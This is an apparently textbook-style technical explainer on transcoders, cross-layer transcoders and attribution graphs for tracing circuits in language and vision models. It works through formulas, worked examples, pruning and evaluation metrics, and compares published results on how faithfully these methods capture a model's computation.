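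The researchers also labelled a circuit of 86 nodes by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". In their reading, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause between the subject and its verb, and the model then moves the subject's number to the end of that clause and promotes the matching verb form there. This small circuit is readable, but it recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

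### A sparse stand-in for the MLP

A per-layer transcoder removes the nonlinearity between features by building it into them. It reads an MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

These are the equations of an SAE with a different target. The transcoder is an MLP with many more hidden units than the original MLP, but only a few are active at a time.

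In the French example, a single transcoder feature can replace the neuron. Its encoder direction is the sum of the directions for French and legal text, its bias is −1, and its decoder direction is the one for French legal text. The encoder and decoder directions are the same for every input, and only the feature's activation changes.

Training a transcoder to imitate an MLP doesn't seem to make its features harder to interpret than an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to favour either. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features. But the researchers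 chose the learning rate using only transcoders, so the SAEs may have been at a disadvantage.

### The weight between two features

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the link between two features follows from the additive structure of the residual stream. A feature $j$ in a later layer reads the stream $x$ along its encoder direction $e_j$. Before the ReLU, its value is

$$h_j=e_j\cdot x+b_j.$$

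This value is the feature's pre-activation. The stream is a sum of the token embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote, so $h_j$ is also a sum, with one term for each of these contributions. Each MLP's output is in turn approximately a sum of transcoder features, in which feature $i$ contributes its activation $z_i$ times its decoder direction $d_i$. The part of $h_j$ that comes from feature $i$ through the stream is therefore

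$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only the first factor changes with the input, because the second depends only on the trained weights. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the weight between the French direction (0.6, 0.8) and a reader along (1, 0.5) is 1, so a French activation of 2 adds 2 to the reader's pre-activation.

Replacing $d_i$ with a token's embedding in the same product gives the token's direct effect on a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, the tokens with the largest products include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Eastern European surnames.

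Dunefsky and colleagues tried to infer from the weights what certain features detect, without reading any of the text that activates them. One feature in the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers received strong contributions from semicolon features at the same token. Features at earlier tokens also contributed, including ones for years, surnames and opening brackets. They guessed that the feature detects semicolons in citations, and the text that activated it most strongly turned out to include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

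Two features can have a large weight between them even if the model never uses the link. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have overlapping directions by accident. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights between features in an 18-layer model with how often the features were active together over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a substantial share connected features that were never active on the same token, so those weights had no effect on the model's behaviour, at least on that text.

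To filter out accidental links, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target is active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this correction moved many unrelated features down the list of strongest connections. But it also ranked some links with tiny weights highly. It handles suppression badly too, because if one feature always keeps another off, the two are never active together and the formula gives their link a strength of zero.

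### Links that pass through attention

A feature can also affect features at later tokens, because attention heads copy information between positions. For each earlier token, a head computes an attention weight $\alpha$, which sets how much it takes from that token, and multiplies the token's stream by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what it copies. A feature $i$ at the earlier token therefore contributes

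$$z_i\,\alpha\,(e_j^{\top}W_{OV}\,d_i)$$

to feature $j$ at the later one. Suppose French has activation 2 at token 3 and writes along (1, 0). A head at token 7 gives token 3 an attention weight of 0.5, and its matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). A feature at token 7 that reads along (0, 1) then receives 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.

The attention weight is difficult to handle because the head computes it from the streams at both tokens and passes it through another nonlinear function. Dunefsky and colleagues follow the standard practice of freezing $\alpha$, which means treating it as a constant fixed at its value on the prompt. The contribution is then linear in the feature's activation. Because $\alpha$ is frozen, the analysis can trace what a head copied but not why it attended to that token.

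Over several layers, a feature's output can reach the same target by many routes, some through the stream alone and others through one or more heads. Let $P_{i\to j}$ be the sum of all these routes, where a route's matrix is the product of its steps. A step along the stream is the identity matrix, and a step through a head is $\alpha W_{OV}$. The total contribution is

$$A_{i\to j}=z_i\,(e_j^{\top}P_{i\to j}\,d_i).$$

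One backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target feature's encoder direction, computes the contributions of every earlier feature at once, so there is no need to list the routes between them.

### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph collects these contributions for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later MLPs as well as their own, but the steps are the same with per-layer transcoders:

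1. **Run the original model** on the prompt and record its attention weights, its MLP outputs and the numbers by which layer normalisation divides the stream.
2. **Replace every MLP** with its transcoder.
3. **Freeze attention and normalisation** at the recorded values. The only nonlinear functions left are the ones inside the transcoder features.
4. **Add the errors back.** At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the real MLP output and add the difference as a constant vector. Each of these vectors becomes an error node.
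5. **Compute the edges.** Each edge is a contribution $A_{i\to j}$, an activation times a weight.
6. **Prune** the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The error nodes in step 4 correct mistakes that would otherwise build up from layer to layer. A model with transcoders in place of its MLPs but no corrections is called a replacement model. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only about half of their test prompts, which excluded easy predictions. Steps 3 and 4 turn it into a *local* replacement model, which matches every activation and output of the original exactly, but only on the prompt it was built for.

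The finished graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and outputs. An output node is the logit of a possible next token, the score that the model converts into a probability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead, uses as output nodes the fewest tokens that together cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path traced backward ends at one or the other.

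The edges into a feature, plus a constant bias, add up to its pre-activation. Breaking down the activation would be less useful. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, points out that the sum is exact only before the ReLU and still carries information when a feature is off. If French adds 3 to a feature and legal text subtracts 5, the feature's activation is 0, but breaking down its pre-activation of −2 shows that legal text switched it off. However, the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues include inactive features only if a researcher adds them.

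Once the transcoders are trained, producing an attribution graph takes little computation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tracing took seconds for the Qwen 3 model with 600 million parameters and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source library for producing these graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as input.

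### Why matching outputs don't prove matching steps

The local replacement model's outputs match the original model's exactly because error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. If no transcoder feature were ever active, the error nodes would contain the full output of every MLP. The final prediction would still be exact, but the graph would contain no information about what the MLPs do.

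Small errors are better evidence that a transcoder matches the MLP's computation, but they don't prove it. Suppose the MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ is 1 for French text, $b$ is 1 for legal text, and each is otherwise 0. The transcoder has learned a feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and writes in the same direction. On a French legal document, both return 1, so the error is zero. The graph shows an arrow from French but none from legal text, although the model used both. On a French recipe, the MLP would return 0 and the transcoder 1.

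If all the French in the training text was legal, the transcoder would have made no mistakes in training, so training would not have corrected its rule. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that equals a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement model's steps match the original model's, and they test it by making the same change to both models and comparing the effects.

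### A graph small enough to compute by hand

The amount of a prediction that passes through error nodes can at least be measured from the graph. Consider a prompt of one token, with an embedding E, a feature F at layer 1, a feature G at layer 2, an error node R from layer 1 and one output T. Let F have activation 2 and G have activation 4, and let the edges be as follows:

| Target | From E | From F | From G | From R | Total of absolute values |
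|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| G | 0 | 3 | – | 1 | 4 |
| T | 1 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 10 |

The edge from F to G, for example, is F's activation of 2 times a weight of 1.5. The edges into G add up to its activation of 4, and the output's logit is 1 + 2 + 6 − 1 = 8.

To compare nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total going into its target node, so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, F gets all its input from E, while G gets 0.75 from F and 0.25 from R. The output gets 0.1 from E, 0.2 from F, 0.6 from G and 0.1 from R.

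A path's strength is the product of the normalised edges along it. The path from E through F and G to the output has strength 1 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The matrix $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, and $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths. Adding up all lengths gives the influence matrix:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The sum always ends, because edges only run forward through the model. For the output of this graph it consists of three terms:

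| Steps to the output | E | F | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Influence (total)** | **0.75** | **0.65** | **0.60** | **0.25** |

**Average path length** measures how many steps separate the prompt from the output. The paths from E have strengths of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 for one, two and three steps, so the average is

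$$\frac{1(0.10)+2(0.20)+3(0.45)}{0.75}\approx2.5.$$

**The replacement score** is the share of the output's influence that starts at token embeddings instead of error nodes. Only paths that avoid error nodes all the way back to the prompt count towards it. Here the score is 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 comes from R.

**The completeness score** gives partial credit. For each node with inputs, it takes the share that doesn't come directly from error nodes, which is 1 for F, 0.75 for G and 0.9 for the output. It then averages these shares, weighting each feature by its influence and the output by 1:

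$$\frac{0.65(1)+0.60(0.75)+1(0.9)}{0.65+0.60+1}\approx0.89$$

The replacement score falls as computations get longer, even when completeness stays the same. If every node in a graph gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 however deep the graph is, but a path of three steps keeps $0.9^3\approx0.73$ of its strength and a path of ten steps keeps 0.35. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score and still lose most of a long chain of reasoning.

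Real graphs show a similar gap. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B and scored their graphs on the same 100 prompts. Average completeness was between 0.89 and 0.90, while the average replacement score was between 0.58 and 0.62. Error nodes therefore supplied only about 10% of the direct input to influential nodes but accounted for about 40% of the influence on a typical output.

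A transcoder with a better replacement score isn't always more accurate. The version with the worst reconstruction left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, yet had the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to it having more active features (452 per token, compared with at most 360 for the others), which gave influence more routes around the error nodes.

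Dropping the signs also has a drawback, because influence then measures how much passes along an edge, regardless of whether it changes the result. If a feature receives contributions of +10 and −10 from two sources and +3 from a third, the first two cancel, and the third accounts for the feature's entire activation. Yet in the normalised graph, each of the first two has more than three times the third's influence.

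### Pruning

Pruning uses the same influence scores. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the outputs, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. In the small graph, E, F, G and R have a total influence of 2.25. E, F and G are the smallest set that covers 80% of it, with a combined influence of 2.00, so pruning removes the error node, R. A pruned graph can therefore look cleaner than the computation it describes, and researchers count whatever they remove as error when they score the graph.

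On a typical prompt, pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues give one example at several thresholds, for a prompt that ends in an acronym:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

There is no single correct threshold. Ameisen and colleagues chose their threshold by hand so that a person could read the graph, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps 95% of edge influence instead of 98%. Two published graphs can therefore differ in size just because they use different thresholds.

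### How a model completes an acronym

One of the clearest published graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Because "DAG" is a single token, the model has to combine all three letters before it outputs any of them.

The graph has three main paths, which begin at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word lead to features that promote its first letter in the right position. Ameisen and colleagues label these by what they promote, with underscores for the other letters, so "say D\_" promotes tokens that start with D. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs amplify it. The "Digital" and "Analytics" paths meet in "say DA\_", and all three lead to "say DAG", which raises the logit for the token "DAG". Other features detect that the text is in an acronym and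 that the acronym already contains an N, and these also raise the logit.

Here the model uses one concept to compute another, which is one of the four things that can happen to a concept. The "Digital" and "say DA\_" features are active at different tokens and have different effects, so searching for similar directions or shared inputs would not connect them. The attribution graph does connect them, because it tracks which features contribute to others rather than which features are similar.

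The diagram with three paths is much simpler than the graph it summarises. Three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The researchers merged them into one group, or supernode, because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. They make such groups by hand because no automatic method they tried could handle every case, so the diagram depends on human judgement about which differences between features to ignore.

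The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show because it holds attention patterns fixed.

They tested the paths by setting each group of features to the negative of its original value while keeping attention frozen. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA\_". An effect on the next feature in a path is nearly guaranteed, because the edge already measures how much one feature writes along the direction the next one reads. Effects further along the path are better evidence, such as when suppressing "Digital" weakens "say DA\_" through "say D\_".

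Reversing "say \_A" or "say DA\_" changed the logit for "DAG" only slightly. The effect of "say \_A" became visible when the researchers set it to −5 times its original value, far outside what the model would produce on this prompt. They note that "say \_A" contains just one feature, compared with six for "say D\_", and acts on the output only through "say DA\_". For each group, they also chose the range of layers in which suppression had the largest effect on the logit. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the order of the steps than for the exact size of each contribution.

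## What is gained by letting one feature write to many later layers?

Ameisen and colleagues drew the acronym graph with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) instead of the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) that Dunefsky and colleagues used. If ten MLPs in a row strengthen the same concept, a PLT graph needs ten near-identical features, while a single CLT feature can write to all ten MLP outputs. This makes the graph shorter and easier to read, but a CLT needs far more decoder weights, and the shorter graph may leave out something the model does.

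### One encoder and many decoders

Let $x^\ell$ be the stream just before the MLP at layer $\ell$, and let $y^\ell$ be that MLP's output. The features at layer $\ell$ read only $x^\ell$, but the prediction of $y^\ell$ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write there:

$$z^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}z^k$$

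With only the term $k=\ell$, this would be a per-layer transcoder. All layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_\ell\lVert y^\ell-\hat y^\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_i\rVert\,z_i\big),$$

where $D_i$ is one long vector made by joining all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function rises steeply and then levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active features. If $c\lVert D_i\rVert=2$, an activation of 1 costs 0.96 and an activation of 2 costs 1.00, which leaves little reason to shrink strong activations. As with the combined crosscoder penalty, joining the vectors makes extra layers cheap, which gives a CLT an incentive to skip steps that the model takes.

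The edge between two features now includes everything the first one writes before the second one reads. If feature $i$ reads at layer $\ell_i$ and feature $j$ at layer $\ell_j$, the edge is

$$A_{i\to j}=z_i\sum_{\ell=\ell_i}^{\ell_j-1}e_j^{\top}P_{\ell\to j}\,d_i^{\,\ell},$$

where $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_j$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$, and $P_{\ell\to j}$ adds up the routes from that layer to $j$ with attention frozen.

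Suppose a French feature reads at layer 1, has activation 2, and writes (0.5, 0) at layer 1, (0.3, 0.2) at layer 2, (0, 0.4) at layer 3 and (0, 1) at layer 4. A feature that reads at layer 4 along (1, 0.5), at the same token, receives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1 per unit of activation, or 2.2 in total. The write at layer 4 is excluded because it happens after the second feature reads. The graph shows a single arrow with a weight of 2.2, not how much each layer supplied.

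### Shorter paths from prompt to output

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of PLTs for their 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total. They published these figures:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | an analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

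Each of these numbers almost certainly comes from a single example graph, because the paper lists each one beside a link to one graph and never calls them averages. The paper describes the graphs as representative but also says it links to graphs with especially high or low scores, so the gaps may be larger than usual. The averages, from an evaluation set of 260 prompts, appear only in plots. They are also better for CLTs, and switching from PLTs to CLTs improved them more than any other change to the method.

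In the second example, the two graphs are almost equally complete, but their replacement scores (the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error node) differ by 24 points. Path length could explain most of this difference. If each step keeps 80% of the influence in the CLT graph and 78% in the PLT graph, then 2.3 CLT steps keep $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ and 3.7 PLT steps keep $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$. Both results are close to the published scores, though this is partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt. On this reading, CLT features explain each node's inputs only slightly better than PLT features do, and most of the gain comes from having fewer steps at which errors can enter. Having fewer steps is an improvement only if the model's own computation is that short.

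CLTs also do better when nothing corrects their errors. The replacement model built with the largest CLT matched the 18-layer model's next token on 50% of test prompts and did better than one built with PLTs. The prompts were short random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, with the books left out. The researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

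They also trained CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic. The best results for the two models were:

| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | Reconstruction error | Active features per token (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 3 billion | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

The first layer of the 18-layer model has no MLP, so an L0 of 88 means about five active features for each of the other 17 layers.

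CLTs did not clearly outperform PLTs when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. The directions of the effects matched about equally well for both kinds of transcoder. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but their errors grew slightly faster over several layers.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" calls for the answer "Denmark". In the PLT graph for this prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaces this chain with features at layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

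One reason for this repetition is that the residual stream grows with depth and layer normalisation divides by its length, so later blocks receive an unchanged Copenhagen component more and more weakly. Later MLPs can make up for this by writing the concept again. But for explaining why the model answered "Denmark", seven nodes that each represent Copenhagen are no more useful than one.

The shorter path is also less likely to break. Tracing backward through seven features works only if the dictionaries contain all seven. If each had an independent 90% chance of being there, all seven would be present $0.9^7\approx48\%$ of the time. An error node replaces any missing feature, and the path back to the prompt ends there.

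But in the PLT graph, some of the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other in turn through the later layers. The network itself has no loop, since each layer runs only once. The CLT graph doesn't contain this exchange because its Copenhagen features receive their activation at layer 1, before any Denmark feature could contribute.

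The two graphs therefore predict different results for the same experiment. If the exchange is real, suppressing Denmark in a middle layer should weaken what later layers write about Copenhagen. According to the CLT graph, it should make no difference, because the layer 1 features have already fixed those contributions. Ameisen and colleagues don't settle which graph is right, but they conclude that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here to the extent that the original model also has the exchange.

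### What the extra decoders cost

In a model with $L$ layers, a CLT feature at the first layer needs $L$ decoder vectors, while a feature at the last layer needs one. With $m$ features per layer, a CLT has $mL(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors, which grows with the square of the number of layers, compared with $mL$ for a set of PLTs. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and 8 billion parameters, a CLT needs 18.5 times as many decoder vectors as PLTs with the same number of features. At 32,768 features per layer and 4,096 stream dimensions, the CLT's decoders have about 89 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the model.

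Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate 3,844 hours. CLT training also requires GPUs to exchange much more data than PLT training.

With the same amount of training computation, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. Each CLT feature takes more computation, but a CLT makes up for this by needing far fewer features to reach a given quality. In the earlier crosscoder experiments, separate sparse autoencoders reached a lower loss than crosscoders for the same amount of computation. The two results are compatible because the crosscoder comparison was about reconstructing the residual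 stream, while the later one also covers the quality of attribution graphs.

### Replications and cheaper designs

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, reports replications on open models. The researchers trained many transcoders for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, then compared replacement scores at different levels of sparsity. CLTs generally beat PLTs, even with the same number of parameters. But the PLTs were "not dramatically worse", which suggests that the typical gap is smaller than the one between 0.61 and 0.37 in the telephone example.

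The collaboration also tried to get the benefits of a CLT for less. A skip transcoder is a PLT with an extra linear map from the MLP's input to its output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{skip}}x$$

All features share the map, which transforms what earlier features wrote to the stream and passes it on. Each feature therefore has some influence on later MLP outputs without needing its own decoder for every layer. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that shared maps of this general kind might capture most of the benefit of CLTs, and Oskin's finding that all concepts share a common rotation makes the idea plausible.

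Skip transcoders rebuilt the MLP outputs more accurately, but on GPT-2 this did not significantly improve the replacement score. On Llama they did somewhat better than ordinary PLTs, though by less than CLTs did. The researchers suspect that the skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything it carries counts toward reconstruction accuracy, while the replacement score includes only the part that comes from features.

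Another design, the incremental CLT, gives each feature one encoder and one decoder at every layer it covers. The feature's activation at a layer is the running total of what its encoders have read so far. All features that write to a layer can then share that layer's decoder weights, and training takes about as much computation as for PLTs. Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With a skip connection added, they matched ordinary CLTs of the same size, a result the researchers were still investigating. A third variant reused a feature's decoder weights at every layer, with learned adjustments to its strength. It did no better, as would be expected if most features change direction as they pass through the layers.

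Training the transcoders to imitate the model's output was no substitute either. The researchers fine-tuned skip transcoders for GPT-2 to keep the model's predictions close to the original's when all of the transcoders were in place. This reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20 and left reconstruction about the same. But the replacement score, which measures how much of the attribution graph the features account for, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

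Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a larger gap of this kind when they kept only the most strongly active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the result with a trained linear map. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs much better. Ameisen and colleagues, who used no such correction, had found neurons clearly worse than both PLTs and CLTs. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons had lower replacement scores than the transcoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, but not lower than TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active. The advantage of a learned dictionary over plain neurons therefore depends on the measure and on how well the dictionary was trained.

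The collaboration recommends training transcoders for sparse graphs with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest, rather than training for the final sparsity directly.

### Sharing a budget across layers

The Qwen3-8B experiments by Zhuo and colleagues address another difficulty with CLTs, choosing how many features can be active at each layer. With JumpReLU, training determines the number at each layer, but the total can be controlled only indirectly. An ordinary TopK rule sets the same number for every layer, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten active features per layer, a CLT left 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

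Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all 36 layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token. It ranks them by each feature's activation times the joint length of its decoder vectors, which reflects how much the feature would write in total. All the versions below are CLTs with 32,768 features per layer, including "per-layer TopK", where only the selection of features is done layer by layer. The batch version sets one limit on the number of features kept across all the tokens in a training batch.

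| Training method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer batch TopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK gave most of layers 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 active features, and the last layer fewer than one on average. The hardest layers improved by 1.3 to 1.6 points, while the last nine layers got slightly worse. Features from earlier layers partly rebuild the outputs of these last layers, so those layers need few features of their own.

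The improvement over per-layer TopK is small in reconstruction (0.57 points) and clearer in the replacement score (0.04). JumpReLU's poor result is harder to interpret. It left 41% of its features inactive over the last 8 million training tokens, compared with about 3% for the TopK versions. But in the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues had found that JumpReLU, when carefully tuned, was the best choice for CLTs on GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues also used a different sparsity penalty from the original recipe's tanh version, so their experiment doesn't test that recipe.

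A fixed budget makes training faster because the number of decoder vectors to add up is known in advance. On 128 GPUs, computing only with those vectors and exchanging less data cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds.

Enlarging the dictionary reduces error slowly. Unexplained variance fell in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, so doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of the remaining error. Halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, if this trend continued well beyond the tested range of 8,192 to 32,768 features.

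An ordinary university group can train CLTs for smaller models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) published an open library for training, automatic feature descriptions and attribution graphs. They used it to train a CLT of about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s. They compressed the model's activations for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4, with some loss of accuracy. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama. These higher scores don't show that their CLTs are better than the one for Qwen3-8B, because the models and prompts differ. Like the collaboration, they failed to improve the replacement score directly. Training on it gave unstable and noisy results.

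### Images and proteins

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applied CLTs to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences rather than text. The CLTs recovered 82% to 89% of the model's performance at classifying protein families and predicting function. Circuits made from less than 1% of the features kept up to 79% of the model's accuracy.

A direct comparison with PLTs comes from Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in a version with 12 layers. It divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and adds a summary token from which it classifies the image. The researchers replaced the MLPs with PLTs or CLTs of equal sparsity and measured classification accuracy, in per cent. This table covers the replacement of all 12 MLPs, for every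 token or for the summary token alone:

| Image set | Original | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, summary token | CLT, summary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) perform similarly. PLTs are slightly ahead in the harder test, where every token depends on the transcoders. CLTs are slightly ahead for the summary token, but both stay so close to the original model there that the test can hardly distinguish them. When the researchers replaced only the last five MLPs for all tokens, CLTs led by 0.1 to 1 point.

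Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features contribute to the CLT's reconstruction of each MLP output. For patch tokens, most of the contribution comes from the same layer, so the CLT works much like a set of PLTs. This may be why its extra decoders help so little there. For the summary token, many layers contribute, including early ones.

Removing the layer that contributed most to the reconstruction of the last MLP's output lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four layers preserved accuracy. These contributions therefore matter within the reconstruction, but the original model may not build its summary from those layers. A CLT can learn to predict a late MLP's output from early features even when the model computes that output from something in between.

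## When does a cross-layer transcoder skip steps that the model takes?

When several layers build a feature together, a single CLT feature can represent the work of all of them. The same design can also merge two different features when a later layer computes one from the other, so the graph omits a step that the model takes. The exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features may be an example, but nobody knows for certain what the original model does there. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, therefore trained transcoders on a model they had built by hand, so they knew every step in advance.

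### A two-step computation rebuilt in one

The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. It has two MLP layers, residual connections and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Neuron $e$ is active only when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ only in the reverse case, so $e+f$ equals 1 exactly when a XOR b holds. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which needs both XORs to be true:

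$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

All nine values have separate directions in the residual stream. Three of the 16 possible inputs give:

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. Both rebuilt the MLP outputs perfectly. The second-layer PLT's features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and were active only when the whole expression was true, like the real neuron. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT stopped using its second layer. It rebuilt $i$ from first-layer features, which can write directly to the second layer's output.

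Only eight features in this CLT were ever active. Four correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false. On the first input in the table, a single feature sets $e$, $h$ and $i$ at once.

Such a feature is easy to build by hand. One that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$ returns 4 − 3 = 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15, so it can write $i$ without using $e$ or $h$. On inputs where the expression is false, however, two or three of the learned features are active, and their contributions to $i$ cancel.

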